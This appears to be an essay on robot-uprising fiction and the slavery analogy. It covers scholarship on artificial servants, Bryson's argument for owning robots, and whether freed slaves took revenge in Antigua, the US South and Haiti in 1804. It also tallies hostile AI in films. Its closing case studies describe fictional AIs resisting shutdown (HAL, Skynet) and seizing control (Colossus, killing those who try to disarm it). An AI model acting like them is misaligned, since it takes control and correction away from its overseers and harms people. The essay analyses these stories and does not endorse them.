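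Scholars agree that the comparison is old but disagree about its purpose. LaGrandeur, a literary scholar who has written a book on artificial servants in the early modern period, thinks the stories are mainly about the people who make the servants. The maker enjoys the added power an artificial servant gives him, but may then find that the servant has displaced him. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, LaGrandeur bases this view on plays of the English Renaissance: Robert Greene's about Friar Bacon, Christopher Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus*, and Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, in which the spirit Ariel carries out the magician Prospero's wishes. LaGrandeur borrows Aristotle's remark that a slave is a living but separate part of the master's body, so a magician who acts through such a servant has given up some control over his own limbs. In *The Persistent Peril of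 the Artificial Slave*, LaGrandeur (2012) finds the same wish for mastery among the founders of cybernetics, the mid-century science of control systems. On this account, the stories express a fear of losing control, which can happen even if the servant has no grudge.

Dihal (2020), in *Enslaved Minds*, focuses on the servant rather than the maker. People have long lived in ease by passing their work to an exploited underclass, and passing it to machines raises a new ethical problem only if the machines have minds. Dihal compares three works with the history of slave revolts: *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner*, and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels (2014–2016), in which robots do the manual work of a city modelled on Plato's *Republic*. Enslaved people were justified in rebelling, so intelligent machines might be too. More broadly, Dihal argues that uprising stories have little to do with technology and reflect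 "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools". This argument about the right to revolt leaves open whether a machine would go on to punish anyone.

Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, traces American fictional robots to American slavery in particular. In *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture*, Hampton (2015) studies how the domestic slave of the past has become the domestic robot of the future. He told Molinsky, in the podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, that he sees Marxism in *R.U.R.* but *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Nat Turner's rebellion in American robot stories. He teaches that slave narratives and robot stories share a plot in which the hero is born, suffers, joins a household, becomes enlightened, wants freedom, and then plans to escape "or in some instances destroy the master". Killing the master is only one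 possible ending in that outline, and a robot story that followed slave narratives closely would often be about a fugitive.

Hampton's main example is the film *Bicentennial Man*, about a household robot named Andrew. The father tells his daughters that Andrew is property but that they must treat him as a person. Hampton compares this arrangement to slaveholding households, where owners called enslaved people less than human while depending on their humanity.

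In American University's *Lit Professor's Book Analyzes Artificial People in Film and Fiction* (2014), Despina Kakoudaki says the fascination with artificial people isn't about modernity, since it goes back to ancient origin stories. One of the four chapters in her book *Anatomy of a Robot* is about the mechanical slave. The others cover artificial birth, the mechanical body and the cyborg who wonders what it is. She studies how people use artificial beings to define what counts as human, and treats servitude as one of several tests of that.

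Isiah Lavender and Louis Chude-Sokei focus on race. In *Race in American Science Fiction* (2011), Lavender argues that race shapes the genre even where no black character appears, and calls this hidden layer the "blackground". A robot can stand for a group that the author never mentions, and Lavender discusses such robots in the same book as novels directly about slavery, like Octavia Butler's *Kindred*. In *The Sound of Culture* (2016), Chude-Sokei argues that ideas about race and ideas about machines developed together. One of his cases is Joice Heth, an elderly enslaved woman whom the showman P. T. Barnum exhibited in 1835. Barnum encouraged a rumour that she was really an automaton.

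Some of this disagreement comes from studying different examples, which range from Homer and Prospero's Ariel to Rastus. Examples from one period are a poor guide to another. Hampton and Chude-Sokei better explain why a company in 1930 would paint a robot black. LaGrandeur and Kakoudaki can explain why people imagined artificial servants long before there were plantations in America.

### Borrowed suffering

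White actors play all the escaped replicants in *Blade Runner* and also Andrew, whose story Hampton reads as a passage from slavery to civil rights. The obvious objection is that these films use white actors to portray what happened to black people, and let audiences grieve over slavery without showing them any descendants of its victims.

Stories with robot villains draw a related complaint. Everything Is Horrible's essay *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* argues that robot rebellions have long expressed white fears of slave revolts. It favors Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020), which links its machines to systems of oppression rather than to the oppressed. Bailey (2014), in *Rude mechanicals*, calls robots one of the last groups that people can acceptably treat as "Them". He lists the complaints that robots take our jobs, aren't wired like us, and will turn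 on us if we give them too much freedom, and invites the reader to substitute any minority for robots. Jokes about an uprising, he argues, feed "the paranoid fiction that others' freedoms come at the expense of ours".

The Popular Science essay on Hollywood robots defends *Blade Runner* and *Battlestar Galactica* on the grounds that a disguised story about slavery is still about slavery, and that they make audiences confront human ugliness, "however obliquely". Black artists have used the machine revolt too. Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, discusses "Clear", a 1983 track by the Detroit duo Cybotron, in which machines take over the world and erase everything human. Cybotron welcome this as the start of "a brand-new day".

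The defence works only if viewers make the connection. *Battlestar Galactica* makes this easier by showing a human crew abusing a captive machine. A film that opens with the massacre and skips the servitude shows a slave revolt as the masters saw it, and Bailey's complaint applies well to such a film.

### Where the analogy fails

Enslaved people had ties and hopes that did not come from their owners. Those whom traders captured already had families, homes and plans, and those born into slavery formed attachments and hopes of their own. Canning's rules therefore had to stop sales from separating husbands, wives and children. Freedom meant regaining, or having for the first time, something a person already wanted. A new machine may have no home to return to and no relatives to look for, and its designers may have chosen its wishes, including a wish to serve. A writer therefore can't use the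 comparison to work out what such a machine would do with its freedom.

The comparison is also weak on personhood. Slaveholders denied that the people they owned were fully persons, but they can't seriously have doubted their personhood, because they kept relying on it. By 1824, for example, courts in several Caribbean colonies already accepted evidence from slaves under some conditions. By contrast, there is real doubt about whether machines are persons. Molinsky put to Hampton the view of some roboticists that robots can be our servants because they have no consciousness. Hampton answered that defenders of slavery had argued in the same way, by calling slaves unintelligent and not human. They had, but their error about human beings doesn't show that roboticists are wrong about robots. The history is still a reason for care, because people who profited from owning others have a bad record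 of judging who may be owned.

When Molinsky objected that robots are literally not human, Hampton gave a better argument, which doesn't depend on the robot having a mind. He said that treating a thing like a slave has side effects on the person who does it, as owning slaves did in the past.

### Bryson's case for owning robots

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a humanoid robot that had a head and torso but did not function. Visitors kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug the robot, and she replied that it wasn't plugged in. Bryson wrote *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) to correct their view.

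She uses "slaves" to mean owned servants, and explicitly excludes owned people. She argues that servants are useful provided nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that people may rightly own robots, and that it would be wrong to let anyone think robots are persons. People decide what a robot wants, either directly or by deciding how it will learn. It can't feel frustrated unless they give it goals it cannot reach, and it can't mind frustration unless they program it to. They could instead program it to treat a failed plan as a puzzle. On this view, servitude doesn't wrong a robot, and a robot would resent it only if someone had chosen to make it do so.

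Bryson then describes the harms of treating machines as persons. Owners spend time and money on them that they could spend on people. Institutions also escape blame, as when an army says that its robot made an ethical decision and so excuses the commanders who sent it. Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station where the Sunday morning train fails to stop and no one is there to apologise or call a taxi. She argues that builders have a duty to make robots that nobody has obligations to. They should mass-produce the bodies and back up the memories, so that no one hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot in a burning building.

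Many readers objected to the title, and Bryson told Molinsky that she regrets it because she can't stop people from associating slaves with human beings. Other critics asked about a robot that really was sentient. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015, updated 2016), Bryson agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being whose interests count for their own sake. She expects people to own whatever they manufacture, so she concludes that they shouldn't manufacture moral subjects. Her paper *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* puts this as a rule that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". Her position is therefore much closer to her critics' than the title suggests, since both sides condemn enslaving a sentient robot.

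The rule may be hard to follow. Some of the work that people most want to hand over might require a humanlike mind, so a builder would have to give up either the labour or a clear conscience. Bryson's premise about goals is also less secure than it looks, because someone who trains a machine on examples is responsible for how it turns out but may not know what it has learned to want. Builders would also have to recognise a moral subject to avoid making one, so a company could follow Bryson's advice in good faith and still end up owning a person. Bales points out that prominent theories trace consciousness to certain cognitive or information-processing capacities, and that future AIs could have these for all anyone knows.

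## Did people freed from slavery take revenge?

Writers who model their machines on slaves often assume that freed slaves would want revenge. Many slaveholders expected the same, and what happened after slavery was abolished shows how far they were right. This history tests what the stories assume about people, but it does not predict what machines would do, since a machine may lack the memories and feelings that made revenge possible for a freed person.

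### Jefferson's prediction

Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved more than six hundred people over his lifetime, made the best-known prediction. In Query XIV of *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he outlined a plan for ending slavery gradually. Virginia would free the children of slaves, educate them, and send them away as young adults to found a colony. It would then ship in an equal number of white settlers to replace them. Jefferson expected readers to ask why the state shouldn't let the freed people stay and save the expense.

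In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Thomas Jefferson predicted that if freed Black people stayed in the country, it would split into parties and suffer convulsions that would probably end only in "the extermination of the one or the other race". His reasons were white people's deep prejudices, Black people's "ten thousand recollections" of the injuries they had suffered, new provocations, and the differences he believed nature had made between the races.

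Of the causes Jefferson listed, only the recollections have to do with revenge. He listed white prejudice first, and he didn't say which race would exterminate the other. His fear was still closer to the revenge assumption than Canning's, because he imagined people who knew exactly what had been done to them, while Canning imagined a freed man as a strong creature with no moral sense. Jefferson left out the possibility that freed people would remember all of it and want other things more than revenge.

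### The British Caribbean

On 1 August 1834, Britain ended slavery in most of its empire, including its Caribbean colonies. Parliament paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. Most colonies also made freed people keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", a system that lasted until 1838. Antigua's assembly skipped the apprenticeship and freed nearly 30,000 people at once, on an island with only about 2,000 white residents. That makes Antigua an obvious place to look for massacres of former owners.

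Planters had warned for decades that emancipation would bring bloodshed and ruin. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson answered them in 1823 with *Thoughts on the Necessity of Improving the Condition of the Slaves*, which argued that freeing enslaved people would be safe. American defenders of slavery made similar predictions, so the American Anti-Slavery Society sent James Thome and Horace Kimball to study the results of emancipation in Antigua, Barbados and Jamaica, where they spent six months of 1837.

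Thome and Kimball, in *Emancipation in the West Indies* (1838), describe the last night of slavery in Antigua. Methodists packed their chapels, and in St John's the congregation knelt in silence while the clock struck midnight. The first of August was a Friday, and the freed people had a holiday until Monday. Most spent Friday in church. Thome and Kimball heard of no riots or dances, and planters told them that they no longer worried about insurrection.

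The two men were abolitionists, and the society had sent them to collect evidence for abolition. They are a weak source on how contented people were, and planters who wanted to mortgage their estates also had reason to sound optimistic. But no massacre took place, and the two men could hardly have hidden one, because defenders of slavery in America would have been glad to publicise it.

Other islands were less calm. In St Kitts, apprentices refused to work and the governor declared martial law, and in Trinidad crowds protested against having to wait another six years. They were angry that the government had postponed their freedom, but they didn't start killing their old masters. The most serious exception came in October 1865, when several hundred Jamaicans with grievances about unfair courts and a shortage of land marched on the courthouse at Morant Bay. The militia fired on them, and the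 crowd killed eighteen people, including the chief magistrate. Government forces then killed more than four hundred. Some of the crowd may well have been avenging old wrongs, but apprenticeship had ended twenty-seven years earlier, and they had new complaints.

### The Christmas scare of 1865

News of Morant Bay alarmed white people in the American South, where the Civil War had just ended and four million people were newly free. That autumn a rumour spread that freed people planned to rise up around Christmas, seize the land and kill white people. In *The Anatomy of Fear* (1976), the historian Dan Carter found no evidence of such a plot.

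Freed people had their own rumour, that the federal government would give them land at Christmas. They had some reason to believe it, because in January 1865 General William Sherman had set aside a strip of the south-eastern coast for freed families, in plots of up to forty acres. President Andrew Johnson later ordered most of it returned to its former owners. In a 1997 article, Steven Hahn treats the two rumours as parts of one political struggle. Freed people talked about a coming division of the land, and landowners took this talk as a threat to seize the land by force.

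White militias responded by searching freed people's cabins for guns. Christmas passed without an insurrection, but there were riots in several cities. Baptists and the American Civil War's *December 29, 1865* describes how white leaders in Richmond tried hard to blame a riot in Alexandria, Virginia, on Black aggression.

White people committed most of the racial violence of 1865 and 1866. Jefferson had been right to list white prejudice first among the likely causes of conflict after emancipation. In Memphis in May 1866, white mobs that included policemen killed forty-six Black people and burned Black churches and schools. In New Orleans that July, another white mob killed dozens of people, most of them Black, at a convention in support of votes for Black men.

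Freed people mostly spent those years building lives. They walked long distances and placed newspaper advertisements to find relatives their owners had sold away, sometimes decades earlier. Couples registered marriages that the law had never recognised. Congregations left white-run churches to found their own, and adults went to new schools alongside children. Above all, freed people wanted land. Where they couldn't get it, they bargained over wages and refused to work in gangs under an overseer.

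In a famous case from 1865, a Colonel Anderson of Tennessee wrote to Jourdon Anderson, whom he had enslaved, to ask him to come back to work. Jourdon Anderson, by then living in Ohio, sent a reply that newspapers printed. He asked the colonel to prove his good faith by paying the family's back wages, which he calculated at $11,680. He also sent his regards to the man who had taken away the colonel's pistol while the colonel was shooting at him.

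Some freed people did take revenge. In May 1864, Black Union soldiers in Virginia captured William Clopton, a planter notorious for his cruelty. Their general had him tied up and handed a whip to William Harris, a soldier Clopton had once owned. Harris gave him fifteen or twenty lashes, and then three women Clopton had beaten took their turns. This was retaliation, but they were punishing one man for what he had done to them, and they let him live. Uprising stories need a much broader revenge, in which freed people hold every member of the master class responsible.

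### The war before the Haitian killings

What happened in Haiti is much closer to the robot uprising stories. In early 1804, soldiers, most of them former slaves, killed most of the French civilians left in the country on the orders of a head of state who had also been a slave.

The killings came more than a decade after those people first won their freedom. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted, burning plantations and killing many white people, and by 1793 they had forced France to abolish slavery there. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who ordered the 1804 killings, spent much of the revolution as a French general, defending abolition against other European empires. Gaffield (2025) stresses this part of his life, which people tend to forget, in *Jean-Jacques Dessalines*, an interview about her biography of him.

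White planters went on living in the colony alongside a free and heavily armed Black majority. Jean Decout, a French doctor there, left a memoir, which Cousseau (2019) edited for publication in *Apperçu succinct sur les derniers évènements de St Domingue*. Decout detested Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who governed the colony by 1801, and accused him of secretly organising murders of white people. But he also wrote that farming and trade were reviving under Toussaint and that the future looked bright.

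Then Napoleon sent an army. According to Decout, Toussaint responded by ordering his generals to kill the whites and burn any town they couldn't hold, because the French were coming to restore slavery. The general in the south ignored the order and joined the French. Elsewhere Toussaint's forces killed large numbers of civilians. The estimates Girard collected for a 2005 article range from 3,000 to 12,000, and all of them come from French officers.

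Toussaint was right to suspect the French. Nessler's *The Rochambeau Genocide* explains that Napoleon partly revoked the emancipation law in 1802, which turned the expedition into a campaign of re-enslavement. The French seized Toussaint and shipped him to France. After yellow fever killed the French commander, Charles Leclerc, the Comte de Rochambeau succeeded him and set out to win by mass murder. He imported hundreds of attack dogs from Cuba, and some of them ate prisoners alive in front of spectators. His forces burned people alive and massacred soldiers who had already surrendered.

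Decout watched the same campaign in the southern port of Les Cayes. The French picked up Black and mixed-race people in the streets in the morning and drowned them in the evening. They liked to hang people on Sundays, when country people came to town to sell their goods and would have to see it. Later they began to drown the richest and most respected men of colour, including one who had saved more than two hundred white people. When the survivors revolted, they burned sugar works and took the planters' property, but they sent the planters into town unharmed.

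Girard (2013), in *French Atrocities during the Haitian War of Independence*, notes that the French expedition's leaders wrote of a war of "extermination" that would destroy the colony's adult Black population. He concludes that the French atrocities only partly meet the modern standard for genocide, because the French lost before they could carry out the extermination and, he thinks, were targeting a rebellious class more than a race. Age of Revolutions' *Genocidal Imaginings in the Era of the Haitian Revolution* (2016) describes a similar idea in an earlier letter from the Marquise de Rouvray, a colonist's wife, who outlined for her daughter the "destruction or deportation" of all the free people of colour.

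### The killings of 1804

The French army left at the end of November 1803, but a few thousand French people stayed behind. On 29 November, Dessalines and two other generals promised to treat those who respected Haitian freedom "as brothers". *I Have Avenged America* (Gaffield, 2025) traces how Dessalines abandoned that promise within five weeks. The French commander, Rochambeau, had signed a treaty that let him evacuate without admitting defeat, and Dessalines was preparing for another invasion. In his independence speech of 1 January 1804, Dessalines said the French were not brothers and never would be, and that they would cause trouble again if they found asylum in Haiti. He called for "a terrible, but just, example" of vengeance to frighten anyone who might try to take away the country's liberty.

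On 30 April a Philadelphia newspaper printed a written order dated 29 February, the *Extract from the Secret Deliberations of the government*. It targeted people who had helped bring about the drownings, hangings and shootings under Leclerc and Rochambeau. If the soldiers had followed it, they would have punished individuals for particular crimes, but they killed French people who had done nothing of the kind.

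The killing lasted from about February to late April, though at Les Cayes it began in January and continued into June. Soldiers had orders to use blades instead of guns so that the noise wouldn't warn the next victims. In many towns, few people died until Dessalines arrived, recounted the crimes of the French and demanded that the troops obey their orders. He reached Port-au-Prince on 18 March, and a merchant captain reported that about 800 people died there and about 50 survived. At first the soldiers spared most of the women. Then Dessalines's advisers pointed out that these women could continue to have white children, and he ordered their deaths too, except for those who agreed to marry non-white men. Before leaving a town he would announce an amnesty, and when French survivors came out of hiding, soldiers killed most of them.

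Some Haitians refused to take part. Nicolas Geffrard, the commander in the south, would not carry out the order and urged women and children to leave. Dessalines summoned him away and gave the job to his deputy. Decout escaped in June because Geffrard had warned him and his maidservant and an American merchant helped him.

Most estimates of the dead fall between 3,000 and 5,000, though some go as high as 7,000. Figures from the time are unreliable. One report gave 3,000 dead at Cap-Haïtien, in the north, where only about 1,700 white people were living. Decout describes soldiers drinking their victims' blood, but he was stranded in Baltimore without money and was asking the French government for free passage home. That gave him a motive to shock, though he is more believable when he condemns his own side.

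Historians disagree about how to describe what happened. In a 2005 article, Girard calls it a genocide that eradicated the white population. Gaffield says that Dessalines executed "some of the French colonists", and points out that frightened French and British observers wrote many of the early accounts. She adds that British and American merchants were safe, Haiti welcomed the Poles who lived there, and some French people received citizenship. These exceptions show that the government chose its victims mainly for being French, not simply for being white. But "some" is too mild a word for thousands of people, including women and children who had no part in the war.

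### Was it revenge or defence?

Dessalines claimed both motives in a proclamation of 28 April, which The Black Agenda Review's *Proclamation* (2021) reprints: "I have saved my country; I have avenged America." He says that Haitians have repaid the French crime for crime, and warns that sixty thousand soldiers are waiting for the next invader. But he says that it would be beneath him to punish the innocent for the crimes of the guilty, and orders the army to leave a "handful of whites" alone.

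Gaffield also accepts both motives. C. L. R. James, the Trinidadian historian who wrote *The Black Jacobins*, called the massacre "not policy but revenge". Revenge on the master class is only one of Girard's five explanations. The others are the French Revolution's example of killing for a cause, thirteen years of war that had made violent death normal, racial hatred, and profit, since Black generals took over the plantations of the dead.

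The fear of re-enslavement was reasonable, because a French general still held the eastern side of the island and wanted to restore slavery there. Expelling or disarming the remaining colonists would have been defence, and perhaps executing men who were plotting with France would have been too. It is much harder to see what danger the small children who were killed had posed, so at least part of the killing was retaliation.

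### Why Haiti and not the others?

Haitians were already free when a European army came to take that freedom back. Nothing similar happened in Antigua or Alabama, although freedom in the American South was certainly under attack. Southern states passed Black Codes, which made it illegal for Black people to be unemployed, stay out past a curfew or own a gun, according to Austin Community College. We're History's *The Not-So-Lost Cause* reproduces an 1867 magazine engraving of a freedman in Monticello, Florida, being sold to pay a fine. Freed people in the South had good reason to fear a return to slavery, but they did not massacre anyone.

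They would also have had very little chance of succeeding. Dessalines, by contrast, had a victorious army, and his enemies were a few thousand civilians whom no French troops could protect. In most of the South, white people outnumbered Black people, and nearly everywhere they had more weapons. Antigua's freed people greatly outnumbered the whites, but British soldiers and warships protected the planters, who also owned almost all the land and could evict a troublesome worker. So peace in these places doesn't prove that nobody wanted revenge, because a man who hated his old master but had no gun might have behaved just like one who had forgiven him.

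The balance of force can't be the whole explanation, though. From about 1794 to 1801, the freed people of Saint-Domingue had weapons, numbers and fresh memories of slavery, and their former masters lived among them, but large-scale killing of white civilians didn't come until the French army landed in 1802. Some white people were murdered in the earlier years, and Decout may be right that Toussaint was behind some of those murders. Decout also describes a rising in the south whose leader had orders to kill all the white men, but a Black general quickly defeated it. Toussaint and Dessalines did have large numbers of people killed during and after a civil war with a rival general, André Rigaud. By Decout's account nearly all of those victims were Black or mixed-race, so this was a struggle for power and not revenge on former masters. The massacre of 1804 followed nearly two years in which the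 French drowned people, burned them and set dogs on them. Freed people remembered slavery throughout this period, so that memory can't explain the timing by itself. The attempt to bring slavery back, and the brutal way the French went about it, explain the timing much better.

The decision in 1804 was also one ruler's, and he had to travel from town to town to get his soldiers to carry it out, even though many of them had been slaves too and some had watched the French murder their families. In the usual uprising story, the machines turn on humanity together, as though each had reached the same conclusion on its own.

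## How often do machines in films and games revolt, and what do they want?

Several people have tried to count how common robot uprising stories are, mostly in films. They find that dangerous machines are common but far from universal, with shares from about 40% to nearly two thirds, depending on who is counting and what they count. But they sort films by tone or outcome, so films with murderous robots are counted the same way whether the robots want revenge or fear being switched off. We have to look at individual works to distinguish these motives.

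### Counting the films

The broadest survey goes beyond film. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, looked at 300 works, some fictional and some not, and sorted what people imagine about AI into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

- *Immortality*, the hope of a much longer life, and *inhumanity*, the fear of losing one's identity.
- *Ease*, the hope of a life without work, and *obsolescence*, the fear of becoming redundant.
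- *Gratification*, the hope that AI can fulfil one's desires, and *alienation*, the fear that people will no longer need each other.
- *Dominance*, the hope that AI will give its owner power over others, and *uprising*, the fear that it will turn on us.

"Dominance" in this scheme is something people want, not domination by a machine. Cave and Dihal connect each hope to its fear through the idea of control. In the last pair, a machine strong enough to defeat an owner's enemies could also defeat the owner, so the fear makes sense even if the machine holds no grudge. The survey of 300 works classifies kinds of hope and fear but doesn't count how often machines revolt.

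The most useful recent source for a tally is *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, a May 2026 essay in Future of Being Human by Andrew Maynard, who writes about technology and the future. Maynard compiled a list of 169 films in which AI is central to the plot, dating from 1927 to 2026 and spanning 31 countries and 21 languages. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, did much of the work. Maynard calls it a "not-always-reliable research assistant" and assessed its work at every step. The full database is public on GitHub.

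Maynard sorted the films into eight types of imagined future and labelled the AI in each as a risk, a benefit, neutral or complex. Of the 169 films, 32% (about 54) show a dystopia, a future substantially worse than the present. Another 22% show what Maynard calls continuation, meaning the present with AI added, and 12% show a gradually improving world. The dystopian share has fallen since 1927. American films are less often dystopian than British or Japanese ones, which surprised Maynard.

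The 32% is the share of films that depict a dystopian future, which is different from the share with hostile machines. Maynard has a separate category, supersession, for films in which machines defeat or displace humanity, so some of the most complete machine victories may not count as dystopias. Some of the dystopias also contain helpful AI, and some of the continuation films contain dangerous AI. Maynard adds that the labels are subjective and that the work isn't yet up to the standard of a published study.

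Nadine Hammele's count bears more directly on what freed machines do. The summary of her doctoral thesis, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, describes a sample of 71 feature films and three basic plots. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) gives a breakdown from Hammele's later book that adds up to 70 films. In 29 films the AI is a threat, to the whole of society in 15 and to individuals in 14. In 20 the plot is about a relationship, usually a romance. The remaining 21 are liberation stories, in which people want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy an AI and the plot is about freeing it.

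Hammele found that the AI in the liberation films is portrayed as good. These films would be hard to sell if audiences assumed that a freed machine would come back to punish them, because the viewer is meant to hope it escapes. Liberation films also outnumber films in which AI threatens society as a whole.

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) tagged 108 robots from 134 popular films. They placed about 15% in a category called "Freedman", for robots that begin as service robots and give up the job during the story. Their two examples are Andrew from *Bicentennial Man* and Sonny from *I, Robot*, neither of whom takes revenge on humanity.

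Other counts find more danger. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a study by the data newsletter Stat Significant, used a model to search more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries for AI characters and classify each one as a friend or a foe. AI appeared in nearly 15% of mainstream films of the 2020s. It was villainous about half the time, a share that has stayed roughly constant for seventy years.

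Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, sorted 157 films by how they end. A dangerous AI is stopped in 81, there is no catastrophe in 56, and the machines win permanently in 20. AI is a serious threat in 64% of the films but wins in only 13%. Boyd explains the gap by arguing that mainstream films need somebody to win by the end. The article also mentions a dataset of 61 films, apparently an earlier version.

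*Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, the kind that interact with people. It found that filmmakers tend to make these robots either extremely sociable or violent and destructive. The sociable ones were slightly more common.

### Why the figures differ

The studies disagree partly because they include different films. Oliveira and Yadollahi studied social robots, which excludes many disembodied military computers. Saffari and colleagues included any film with a robot in it, so *Star Wars* qualifies even though its plot isn't about robots, and C-3PO counts as much as a Terminator would. Hammele used a narrow definition of AI that excluded cyborgs, alien robots and other artificial beings, and included only films from Europe, North America and Australia. *Blade Runner* would probably not count as a film about AI under that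 definition, because its manufactured people are flesh and blood.

Definitions affect the count at least as much. In *M3GAN* (2022), a robot doll sold as a companion for a lonely child kills several people before the family destroys her. In Boyd's scheme this is a threat averted. But the world at the end of the film is much like ours, so someone classifying futures could fairly file it under continuation, along with films where nobody gets hurt. The same film can correctly be included in a count of dangerous AI and left out of a count of dystopias.

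Famous films probably portray AI more darkly than less famous ones. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) examined nine films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb and linked the live-action dystopias among them to pessimism about technology. Maynard notes that a dystopian Hollywood blockbuster will have much more influence than a small independent film, although each counts as one film in a tally. Someone who has seen *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and three *Avengers* films could reasonably think that screen AI is usually trying to kill people, because their sample is different from Maynard's.

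None of these figures measures how often machines seek revenge. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war because, as WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) explains, it can't tell a game from real life. Boyd uses the film to show that a machine can cause a catastrophe without malice. The autopilot in *WALL-E* keeps humanity from going home because it has an old order never to return to Earth. A count of AI threats should include both machines, but neither acts out of a grudge.

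### Eight famous cases

The table below covers eight well-known works, chosen because they often come up in discussions of robot uprisings. It can show how often revenge is the reason when famous machines turn violent. It can't show how often fictional machines turn violent, because the machines do serious harm in all eight works.

| Work | The machines' job | Wrong named | Who strikes first | Stated motive | Aim afterwards | Category |
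|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Running a world war | Having a mind and no way to use it | The machine | Hatred | To torture the last five people | Revenge |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Running a spaceship | None | The machine, after the crew discuss disconnecting it | Protecting the mission | To complete the mission | Defence, perhaps with obedience |
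| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Controlling nuclear missiles | None | The machine, after people cut its link to another computer | Preventing war | To govern the world | Domination |
| *Blade Runner* (1982) | Slave labour and combat in space | Slavery, a four-year life | The replicants, in a mutiny | More life | To live longer | Defence and revenge |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Running national defence | None | The machine | It saw all people as a threat | To kill the survivors | Defence |
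| "The Second Renaissance" (2003) | Domestic and manual work | Killing, exile, war | One robot kills its owner; later, humans start the war | Not wanting to die | Peace at first, later the use of human bodies for power | Defence, then domination |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) | Labour and soldiering | Slavery | The Cylons, in both wars | Several, including punishment for human sins | The Cylons disagree | Revenge, mixed with much else |
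| The geth in *Mass Effect* (2007–2012) | Labour | Their makers' attempt to destroy them | The makers | Survival | To be left alone | Defence |

In all eight works, people built the machines to work for them, but only five describe a wrong that the machines suffered. Revenge is the main motive in one, and an important motive among others in *Blade Runner* and *Battlestar Galactica*. Someone else could classify a few of these works differently, and the last part of "The Second Renaissance" is particularly hard to place.

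### AM

The machine most clearly out for revenge is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". During a world war too complicated for people to manage, the great powers build huge underground computers to fight it. One becomes conscious, absorbs the others, and kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman. When the story opens, AM has been torturing the five survivors for 109 years and won't let them die.

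Ted, the narrator, says that AM "had sought revenge" because its builders had accidentally given it a mind but no way to use it: "AM could not wander, AM could not wonder, AM could not belong." Killing nearly the whole human race didn't change that. AM keeps its last five victims alive because their deaths would end the punishment. When Ted manages to get the other four killed, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself.

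AM's torture of people is retaliation, but it doesn't fully fit the revenge assumption. AM complains of being trapped, and never asks for wages or an end to its orders. Nobody has been able to command it for a century, but this freedom doesn't matter to AM because it is still as trapped as it was on the first day. If AM had been able to leave, Ellison would have needed another reason for it to stay and torture people.

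Ted may not be a reliable witness. He insists that AM has left his mind alone, but his tone suggests otherwise. He also says that all machines innately loathe the people who built them, which would mean AM's particular grievance hardly matters. But Ted didn't invent AM's hatred, because AM makes its own speech about how much it hates humanity.

### HAL and Skynet

In *2001*, the computer HAL starts killing the astronauts only after it learns that they may disconnect it. HAL reports a fault in an antenna part, but the astronauts can't find anything wrong. Two of them shut themselves in a small pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree that they may have to disconnect the computer. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Dave Bowman later demands to be let back into the ship, HAL replies that it knows about the plan and can't allow it. WTOP News says that HAL "begins maliciously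 eliminating the astronauts", but the order of events makes malice doubtful.

HAL also says that the mission is too important for Bowman to put at risk, so it may be protecting its task as well as itself. The film scholar Paula Murphy calls its motives ambiguous in *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (The Conversation, 2024). The sequel, *2010* (1984), settles the question by explaining that officials had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. This order conflicted with HAL's basic job of reporting information accurately, and the conflict drove it mad. In that version, the deaths come closer to harm caused by obedience. HAL doesn't complain in either film about having to run a spaceship.

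Skynet's motive also changed between films. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains that the new defence computer "saw all people as a threat" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them, though nobody had done anything to it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the people in charge of Skynet panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. It then fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russians will fire back and kill its enemies at home.

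Most summaries, including the one from WTOP News, now use the second version, which gives Skynet a much better excuse for attacking. In the first film, Skynet kills billions of people on a guess about what they might do. Both versions count as defence, whether or not the violence is justified or proportionate. The University of Adelaide's *The rise of the machines* (2023) relates *The Terminator* to the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence as long as this doesn't conflict with human safety or human orders. Skynet behaves roughly like a robot that follows this law without those exceptions.

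### Colossus

Colossus has no grievance and little fear. The American government gives this computer sole control of its nuclear missiles so that no one can start a war in anger. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine and asks to be connected to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it.

By the end, the two machines have merged and taken command of the world. Colossus promises an end to war, famine and disease in exchange for obedience, and says that human beings will lose only their pride. Boyd describes Colossus as concluding that peace requires domination. It kills people who try to disarm it, explaining that humans need to learn that it doesn't tolerate interference. This is deterrence, which Stainton distinguishes from revenge.

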